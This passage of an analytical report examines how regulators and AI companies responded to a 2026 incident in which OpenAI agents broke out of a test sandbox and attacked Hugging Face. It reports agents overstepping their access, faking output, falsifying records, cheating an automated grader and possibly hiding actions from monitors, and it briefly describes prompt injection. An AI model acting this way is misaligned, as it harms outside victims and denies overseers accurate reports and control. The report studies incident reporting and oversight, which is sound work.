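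The EU wording comes from the Act, as quoted by the law firms DLA Piper (2025) and act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have more precise deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

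The three state laws share a four-part definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the parts require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

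Arnold and Llerena applied this fourth part to the Hugging Face attack. It was arguable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The evaluation exception probably didn't apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But they thought it would be hard to establish a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. They wrote this in July, before METR found that agents had faked some of their output. That finding makes deception easier to argue but does little to settle whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

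California officials concluded that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta wrote in late November that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition.

Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the definition is circular. A developer has to report an incident only if it shows increased risk, but people often need the report to find out whether it does. The report also has to include little more than a date and a short summary. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the definition keeps excluding escapes like these, the first summary could be nearly empty even if many incidents occurred that year.

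Lawmakers had considered broader rules. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report a model's autonomous behavior within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 contained a similar trigger, but the state later adopted California's narrower definition. The broader triggers did not require proof of deception, but they might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either, because they still required evidence of increased risk. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, considers it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the attack.

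GovAI recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would create more work for regulators. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If developers sent it reports of 20,000 episodes a year, the low end of the "tens of thousands" under investigation in September, each person would have to read more than two each working day. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, aggregated reports for less urgent events, which seem to suit that volume better than a separate report for each escape.

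### The EU's research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The July attack happened during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape into another company's servers fits neither the exemption nor this definition well.

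The European Commission, which enforces these rules, takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce risks such as loss of control from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. On that view, the Commission could punish OpenAI for assessing the risks of its tests badly, even if the tests themselves were exempt research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, partly because the Act regulates AI as a product that companies put on a market.

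Both readings are plausible, but under the narrower one, the rule would begin only when a model goes on sale, and regulators would miss some of the most informative failures. Arnold and Llerena note that the models developers use internally are often more capable than their public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

It is also disputed whether the Hugging Face attack caused the kind of harm that must be reported. The attack killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding, according to Fischer and Presta. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report this attack but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

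OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company did not report its agents' use of the German wiki or their activity in May at RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems episode and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Soares says the Act required the missing report, but Euractiv is more cautious because the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident has to be to require one. OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly, and other developers have a reason to do the same as long as the Commission leaves the threshold unclear.

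### Investigations of AI developers

Senior European Commission officials responded to the summer's incidents on July 31, ten days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. They said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). On August 2 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The 2024 law had already set that date, so its closeness to the attack was a coincidence.

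OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, but that its spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. The companies may have another defense because the attack happened three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

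The US FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, in a probe that began in the summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

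The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. That power is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack, which hurt another company rather than OpenAI's own customers. The FTC would have a simpler case if it found that a developer had promised safeguards it didn't have. Because of the limit on first-time fines, the most likely outcome would be a consent order, which would carry the same risk that outside assessments become routine.

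Australia reacted strongly to an incident that had done little direct harm. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then told the government by emailing a general public inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tighter rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologized and acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The government responded to the unauthorized access and the delay, whereas a rule based only on harm might not have covered the breach at all.

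### Is the response faster than it was for data breaches?

Officials have asked questions about AI incidents sooner than they did about early data breaches, and in more countries at once. California had a notification law before ChoicePoint's disclosure in 2005, but most states did not, and the last of them passed one 13 years later. The EU and California already had AI reporting laws when the first serious escapes became public. The incidents then prompted more action. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which OpenAI had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

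Penalties have not come faster so far. The FTC settled with ChoicePoint for $15 million, more than 1% of the company's annual revenue, 11 months after ChoicePoint disclosed its data breach. The FTC could demand a penalty because ChoicePoint had also broken a law on credit reports. To match that pace, a regulator would have to penalize OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack by June 2027. The maximum penalties also differ widely. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue, which a company earns in about 11 days.

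Much of the new regulation therefore remains untested. The Commission has not opened formal proceedings against either company or decided whether an escape during internal testing counts. New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce their laws, and a bill in Congress would override the incident reporting rules in all three states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed a White House accord in September that commits them to new controls and audits, but no US federal law clearly requires them to report a breakout.

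## Whether small failures predict large ones, and how volume hides the signal

Rules that make companies report near misses are based on the assumption that small failures help predict large ones. If they don't, an organization that gets used to small failures is harmed only by those failures themselves. Only some small failures are predictive, and someone has to find them among all the rest.

### The accident triangle

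The best-known version of this assumption comes from Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents at around 1,500 organizations. In 1931 he concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury, according to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many took it to mean that reducing the accidents at the bottom would also reduce deaths.

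Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) points out that most countries' accident statistics have roughly this shape, but they would have it even if minor and major accidents had nothing in common, because severe accidents are rarer. Suppose a company has 300 sprains and one electrocution a year. If it halves the sprains by teaching people to lift properly, the ratio falls to 150:1, but the company should still expect one electrocution a year.

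In the late 1980s, Michael Taubitz, then global safety director of General Motors, and his colleagues noticed that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to the ones that caused sprains and strains, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. The triangle was "a huge barrier" when they told senior managers, who believed that driving minor injuries almost to zero would also eliminate deaths. Marriott argues in *Triangular fallacy* that there are few if any causal links between minor and major accidents, and that work on the minor ones draws attention away from the most dangerous activities.

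That goes too far as a general rule. *Beyond the Safety Triangle* repeats an example from the safety researcher Andrew Hale, in which an object falls from a crane. It may kill the person below, graze them or miss, but the cause is the same each time. A white paper from the Campbell Institute, described in Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality*, suggests a compromise, which is that only some of the incidents in the triangle could have killed someone, and those have different root causes from the rest. The falling object belongs in that group, unlike the sprain.

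### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The previous July, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 might also be the best ever. These details come from the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the Chemical Safety Board, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

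The injury rate mostly measured personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions. The refinery was getting worse at process safety, which means preventing the leaks, excess pressure and equipment failures that can lead to fires and explosions. Incidents in which material escaped from pipes or tanks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's injury rate also counted a death the same as any other injury, so it could improve in a year when workers died. A contractor had died in a fall at the refinery two months before the executive's visit.

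The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. BP tracked some process safety data but combined it as it moved up the company, so the figures that reached the head of its refining business no longer showed refineries separately.

Other small failures at Texas City were much more informative than the injuries. The explosion happened during the restart of a processing unit, after operators had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without drawing any out. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate alarm did not sound. The liquid escaped through a stack open to the air, although the industry had a safer alternative in flares, which burn off escaping vapor. In the five years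 before the accident, the level had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. The stack had also released flammable material eight times before. Three of those releases were missing from BP's databases, and the refinery investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

As with the shuttle, this could be hindsight, but a comparison available at the time supports the same conclusion. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager told plant managers that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year, and warned that such accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent. Bonuses made them even easier to ignore. In 2003 the refinery stopped counting completed process safety tasks toward bonuses, and the completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

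### What makes a small failure a precursor

A sprained ankle at Texas City said almost nothing about the tower, but an overfilled tower said a lot. A simple model shows why. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a plant has a hidden weakness, such as an unreliable gauge, and that the weakness affects both small and large failures:

| | With the weakness | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a small failure | 50% | 5% |
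| Yearly chance of a large failure | 2% | 0.1% |

At first, the chance of a large failure in a year is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.29%. Then a small failure happens. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the plant has the weakness is now

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

If nobody repairs the weakness, the chance of a large failure in the next year is therefore about 1.1%, nearly four times the original estimate. If the small failure had instead been a sprain, which is equally likely with or without the weakness, the probability of the weakness would have stayed at 10% and the chance of a large failure at 0.29%. A small failure raises the estimated chance of a large one only if the weakness makes both more likely.

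A small failure can also matter because it removes a barrier. Suppose a disaster requires three independent barriers to fail, and each fails on one occasion in 100. All three will fail together on one occasion in a million. If an earlier failure has disabled one barrier, the chance rises to one in 10,000 until somebody repairs that barrier. In practice, barriers are seldom fully independent. Poor maintenance can disable a gauge and its backup alarm together, which makes the true risk higher than these figures.

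A small failure is therefore a precursor to the extent that it shares causes with the large one or removes a barrier against it.

### Four kinds of AI incident

Applying this condition to AI requires specifying a large failure. One example is an agent that does serious damage outside its developer's systems while people cannot stop it.

| Incident | Cause it might share with the large failure | Barrier it might remove |
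|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer | Usually none, if the model simply lacked the knowledge | None |
| An agent deletes a company's database | Permissions that are too broad, or an agent that ignores instructions | Backups, if it deletes those too |
| An agent escapes from its sandbox | Willingness to break a known limit to finish a task | Containment |
| An agent hides its actions from monitors | Willingness to deceive the people in charge | Detection |

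A wrong answer can still be a precursor of a different disaster. If a hospital relies on a model for doses, small dosing errors may share causes with a fatal one. But a developer that cited a falling rate of wrong answers as evidence that its agents were under control would repeat BP's mistake with the injury rate.

An AI agent might delete a database because it misread an ambiguous instruction. It might also understand that it was forbidden to touch the database and delete it anyway because that was the quickest way to pass a test. The damage and the news story could be identical, but the second case is much stronger evidence about how an agent would behave if people could not stop it. The first case still shows that the agent had more access than it needed.

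People disagree most about sandbox escapes. In the Hugging Face attack, the sandbox failed, and an agent with worse aims could have used the same route, so the argument from barriers doesn't depend on what the agents were trying to do. A skeptic can still fairly say that they were trying to cheat on a test, which is a long way from trying to evade human control in general. If so, the escape may share few causes with the large failure.

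Concealment makes the other counts less reliable. Suppose agents break their limits 1,000 times a month and monitors catch 90% of cases, so the developer sees 900. If the agents then learn to hide half of the cases that monitors would have caught, the developer sees 450, which looks like a large improvement even though the agents break their limits as often as before. METR's finding that some of OpenAI's agents had faked output is worrying for this reason, even though the fakes it found were small tests. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that developers moved quickly to lock systems down after the summer's escapes, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

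The total number of AI incidents is of little use for predicting this kind of failure because it combines too many causes. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examined more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six ways in which AI had led to harm, including deliberate misuse, attacks on AI systems, errors by the AI, and failures of human supervision. The database, which had more than 1,200 entries by then, also relies on journalists and so overrepresents attention-grabbing cases. If its total doubled because more people were making fake pornographic images, that would be a serious harm, but the increase would not help predict whether agents stay in their sandboxes.

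These judgments are less certain than the ones about refineries. Investigators have studied many refinery explosions and know what caused them. No AI agent has yet caused the large failure described here, so people can't check which small incidents came before it and have to reason from how it might happen.

### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

People may also ignore a real precursor because many similar warnings came to nothing. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that forecasters confirm no tornado in the area and period of the warning. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tests whether tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, allowing for other influences on casualties. It estimates that where this share was one standard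 deviation higher, a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

This effect is large, but the study infers people's behavior from deaths and injuries, without observing whether anyone took shelter. Two later surveys asked people what they had done, and their results differed. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that the false-alarm ratio in people's counties predicted whether they took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the ratio did not predict protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act.

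The survey by Lim and colleagues may have been a weak test, because the false alarm ratio was high nearly everywhere. It averaged about 87%, and around 30% of participants lived in counties where no warning in the previous five years had been followed by a confirmed tornado. Still, the evidence from tornadoes is too mixed to assume that false alarms always make people complacent.

The evidence on professionals who handle many warnings a day is more relevant to AI monitoring. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians' software had shown them almost 1.3 million reminders to do things like offer a vaccine or order a test. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 a year and accepted about a fifth of them.

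Ancker and colleagues wanted to know whether clinicians ignored reminders because they had too many to deal with or because they had grown used to them over time. The results favored the first explanation:

- For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder.
- For each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient, they were 10% less likely to accept.
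- When the clinic introduced a new reminder, acceptance did not decline over the following months.

The last result is based on only six reminders and 46 clinicians. The study also compared clinicians with one another, so those who got more reminders may have differed in unmeasured ways, and it could not show which of the ignored reminders mattered. But the findings suggest that people can respond weakly to warnings without being habituated in this report's sense, because they can miss important warnings among unimportant ones even on their first day in the job.

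Slow responses can also be reasonable when time is limited. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) found in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* that fewer than 1% of bedside alarms in a children's hospital called for any action, and that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond. A nurse who ran to every alarm would have had little time for anything else, but some of the rare alarms that needed action presumably waited too.

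### A hypothetical triage calculation

Investigators were looking into tens of thousands of AI episodes in September 2026. Nobody has published how many were precursors of something worse, so the following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose monitors flag 20,000 episodes, of which 20 are true precursors. An automated filter catches 90% of the precursors and wrongly passes 5% of everything else. It therefore passes 18 precursors and 999 harmless episodes, or 1,017 cases in all. The filter has done well, since it has removed about 95% of the work and lost only two precursors. But fewer than 2% of the remaining cases are real. If a team has time to review 200 of them, chosen at random, it should expect to find

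200 × 18 / 1,017 ≈ 3.5 precursors.

So the team finds three or four of the 20 precursors, assuming that it recognizes every one it reads. That assumption is generous, since OpenAI's responders traced the June 27 alert to the right test and still let the test continue. The reviewers would also see about 196 harmless cases for every three or four precursors, so they would get used to deciding that cases are harmless.

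Small changes to the example show what limits the team:

| Situation | Cases passed by the filter | Precursors among them | Precursors found in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,017 | 18 | 3.5 |
| Filter catches every precursor | 1,019 | 20 | 3.9 |
| Filter wrongly passes 1% instead of 5% | 218 | 18 | 16.5 |
| Team reviews 400 cases | 1,017 | 18 | 7.1 |
| Twice as many episodes and precursors | 2,034 | 36 | 3.5 |

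Teams gain far more from reducing a filter's false alarms than from increasing its sensitivity, which hardly helps. Yet developers naturally respond to an embarrassing miss by making monitors flag more. If that raises the number of false alarms, the team may find fewer precursors than before.

The most troubling result is in the last row of the table, where the number of precursors doubles. The team still finds three or four, but the number it misses rises from about 16 to about 36. A manager who saw only the team's findings would conclude that nothing had changed. This would happen without the team becoming less careful or anyone deciding to accept more risk.

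### When many incidents make a system safer

Many small incidents can also provide the data needed to find the cause of a potential disaster and prevent it. Heinrich wanted to learn from the many minor accidents to prevent serious ones. People build AI incident databases with the same hope, and Hoffmann argues that tracking incidents helps people discover new risks and respond to them faster.

Volume helps most when comparing conditions. Suppose telling agents about a deadline doubles their rate of escape attempts from 1% to 2%. In 100 test runs of each kind, the expected result is one attempt without the deadline and two with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In 10,000 runs of each kind, the expected counts are 100 and 200, and chance would almost never produce so large a gap. NASA could not launch thousands of shuttles to learn how cold affected the O-rings, but an AI developer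 can run the same test thousands of times. The developer can also apply a successful repair to every copy of the model.

The triage example can support either view of volume, depending on how many causes the 20 precursors have. Any single precursor has about an 18% chance of reaching a reviewer, so if all 20 have different causes, most of those causes will go undiscovered. But if all 20 share one cause, the team needs to find only one of them, and there is about a 98% chance that its 200 cases include at least one. More incidents would then make discovery even more likely.

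Having more incidents helps when they have few causes, when somebody traces each one back far enough to find what it shares with others, and when the repair removes the cause. It does harm when the dangerous cases are rare, differ from one another and look like the harmless ones, because the extra cases then use up reviewers' time. A developer may face both situations at once. Its agents could cheat on tests thousands of times for one well-understood reason, while two or three cases of concealment, with a different cause, sit unread in the same queue.

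The problem at Texas City was too little investigation. Eight releases from one stack were few enough to investigate, and they pointed to the same missing flare. Similarly, any one of the message boards that OpenAI's agents built could have led staff to discover that training was rewarding this kind of communication.

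## Whether AI incidents are being absorbed or acted on

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training twice, more than 1,100 AI workers asked for a way to slow the technology down, and the head of Anthropic called on the industry to do it. Both companies also released more capable models that November. People who worry about AI disagree about whether this was a serious response, partly because they already had different ideas of what a serious response would look like.

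### What people expected from a warning shot

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw about an incident. By definition nothing terrible happens in one, so one person can see a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug, already patched. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users. People found the threats funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out. Microsoft adjusted the chatbot, and people got used to it. If Gwern is right, people who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot have committed to very little, because they can still dismiss an incident as a minor bug. In the experiments on near misses, the same lucky escape could make people either more or less careful, which supports Gwern's argument.

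Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that incidents persuade only people who already know how to interpret them. Suppose an AI system caused deaths in intensive care units at several hospitals. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a software update. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. These campaigners conclude that persuasion has to come before an incident.

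*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, expects the world to respond weakly or in the wrong direction. It points out that COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on making viruses more dangerous in laboratories, even though researchers still debate whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic. The attacks of September 11, 2001, provoked a strong response, but part of it was overthrowing Iraq's government, which was largely unrelated to the attacks and which some US officials had already wanted to overthrow. In August 2025 the supplement predicted that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news".

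That prediction has done badly, since the escapes of 2026 made headlines in many countries. But hundreds of agents attacking another company is more than trying "a little harder", and the supplement's main claim was about what people would do. News coverage doesn't settle that.

A fourth pessimistic view concerns the businesses that use AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red, applies Vaughan's term to companies that gradually come to rely on the output of language models, especially in agents. Rehberger considers these models untrustworthy, so a system that uses them needs security controls that work even if the model misbehaves. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The programmer Simon Willison asked in response whether anyone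 would care about this danger before it caused real economic harm (Willison, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*).

Rehberger's argument fits the earlier examples of postponed repairs and forgotten exceptions. A developer could tighten its own test environments while thousands of its customers gave agents more access each month because nothing had gone wrong yet. Incidents at AI developers wouldn't reveal this, so testing the argument would require data on the permissions businesses grant to agents over time.

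In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue, by contrast, that the summer's events support their expectation of gradual change. Agents misbehaved conspicuously while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and society reacted fiercely even to these small harms. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they leave open how much companies will change.

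Some people who fear human extinction from AI are still hopeful because they think politicians will act before any catastrophe once they understand that an AI disaster could kill them too. They compare this to how governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. On this view, the public is already concerned but lacks attention and understanding, which smaller incidents can supply. The comparison is not very comforting, though, because governments that understood nuclear weapons early raced to build them.

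### Did the Hugging Face attack work as a warning?

Opponents of superintelligence research have proposed conditions that an event must meet to prompt effective action. The table applies them to the attack.

| Condition | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| Leaves time to respond | Unclear. Amodei warned of far worse within 6 to 12 months |
| Makes a visceral impression | Mostly no. It injured nobody and interrupted no service that the general public depends on |
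| Happens suddenly | Partly. The intrusion took three days, but details came out over the following months |
| Surprises people | Yes for many AI researchers, less so for security specialists, who blamed poor precautions |
| People attribute it to AI | Yes. OpenAI confirmed that its agents did it |
| Turns people against faster AI development | Partly. It added to calls for a slowdown, but also to demand for better security |
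| A suitable response is ready | Partly. Ways to contain agents exist, but no agreed way to slow development internationally does |

The attack did best on attribution, a test that many imagined disasters would fail. After a pandemic, for example, people might never learn whether AI had helped design the virus. The attack did worst on visceral impact. Few people had any reason to notice that Hugging Face had been hacked, whereas the 2021 Colonial Pipeline hack left Americans queuing for gasoline.

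These conditions help compare events, but they can't predict much. Whether an event turns people against AI development is nearly the result the conditions are supposed to predict, so they have some of the circularity that Gwern complains about.

People who studied the same evidence also disagreed about how alarming it was. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, many security practitioners saw a company that had neglected basic precautions, while people in AI safety saw a failure of alignment that would get worse. An outside investigator on METR's review went much further than the second group, and thought the attack was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover, citing the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their plans and their attempts to falsify records. The investigator argued that another jump of that size could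 motivate agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, which they would probably be able to do within another six months.

"Halfway" is a judgment about how the agents were inclined to behave, and there is no scale for measuring it. The agents tried to fool an automated grader and made little effort to hide from people, which is also why the investigator worried about the next case. If future agents do try to hide from people, this attack could be the clearest warning anyone gets.

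### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced the first slowdown on August 18, four weeks after it disclosed its role in the attack. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training runs, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it was moving resources toward safety. The slowdown can't be credited to the attack alone, because OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

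The second pause followed a smaller event in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and told Mills that it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had added safeguards and improved alignment. Training restarted on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

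BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes what changed in between. OpenAI barred internet access during training and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses, so the exercise also helped outsiders. The measures in this account all concern containment and don't include the promised improvements in alignment.

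These pauses are the best available evidence against habituation inside OpenAI. In late May, staff saw cases of forbidden internet access and the activity continued. In September, the company responded to limited internet access by halting its most important training. Its response to roughly the same signal had become much stronger in four months. Outside pressure may explain some of this change, since the September pause came during a series of embarrassing disclosures, but habituation would have made the response weaker.

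It is harder to say whether the pause was long enough. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not check the company's reasons beforehand. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

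Pauses can also become routine. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that this one was not the first and probably wouldn't be the last. The company may stop whenever something looks wrong, or it may have learned to treat short stops as a normal part of training, much as companies treat small fines as a business expense. The only way to tell is to see whether a pause ever lasts longer than planned because the company failed to solve the problem.

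### Calls to slow down

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Automated development here means using AI to build better AI. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed. So did 267 people who withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

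The letter asked for the ability to slow down, a much weaker request than a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes tools for use if slowing ever becomes necessary. OpenAI's statement of support, reproduced in TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed that need "at some point in the future". Some signers had doubts even about this. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments from the letter's website, including one from Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

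*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the signers also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. Each developer might prefer that everyone slow down, yet still lose customers and staff if it did so by itself. This kind of inaction differs from habituation, in which people stop feeling alarmed. The signers said they were alarmed and carried on because their competitors would. More incidents won't necessarily lead companies to slow down, because the obstacle is coordination.

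Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers had to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. The essay gave the speed of recent progress as one reason, and it also pointed to the Hugging Face attack, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). The plan had three parts:

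- Developers would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of an employee.
- The US government might grant antitrust waivers, so that companies could agree on safety standards.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that companies elsewhere didn't speed up.

Anthropic said it would start on the first part alone, and Sam Altman quickly committed OpenAI to that part too. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact. The dismissal makes the access evaluators actually get more informative than the promise, though it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its commitment.

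The attack can't have started this movement, because Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development more than a month earlier, in early June (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). The timing of the later calls suggests that the attack increased support for an existing idea.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether companies should set the pace. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A leader has less to lose from a slowdown than its rivals, which is a good reason to check who benefits from any particular rule, but doesn't make the concern insincere or the proposal wrong.

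Two departures that week were stronger evidence of concern than a signature, because leaving a job is a bigger sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped in a race. But resignations can also make companies more likely to absorb incidents than act on them. If the most alarmed employees leave, the remaining staff will be calmer on average even if nobody has changed their mind.

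### What happened to the pace?

Releases continued in November with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

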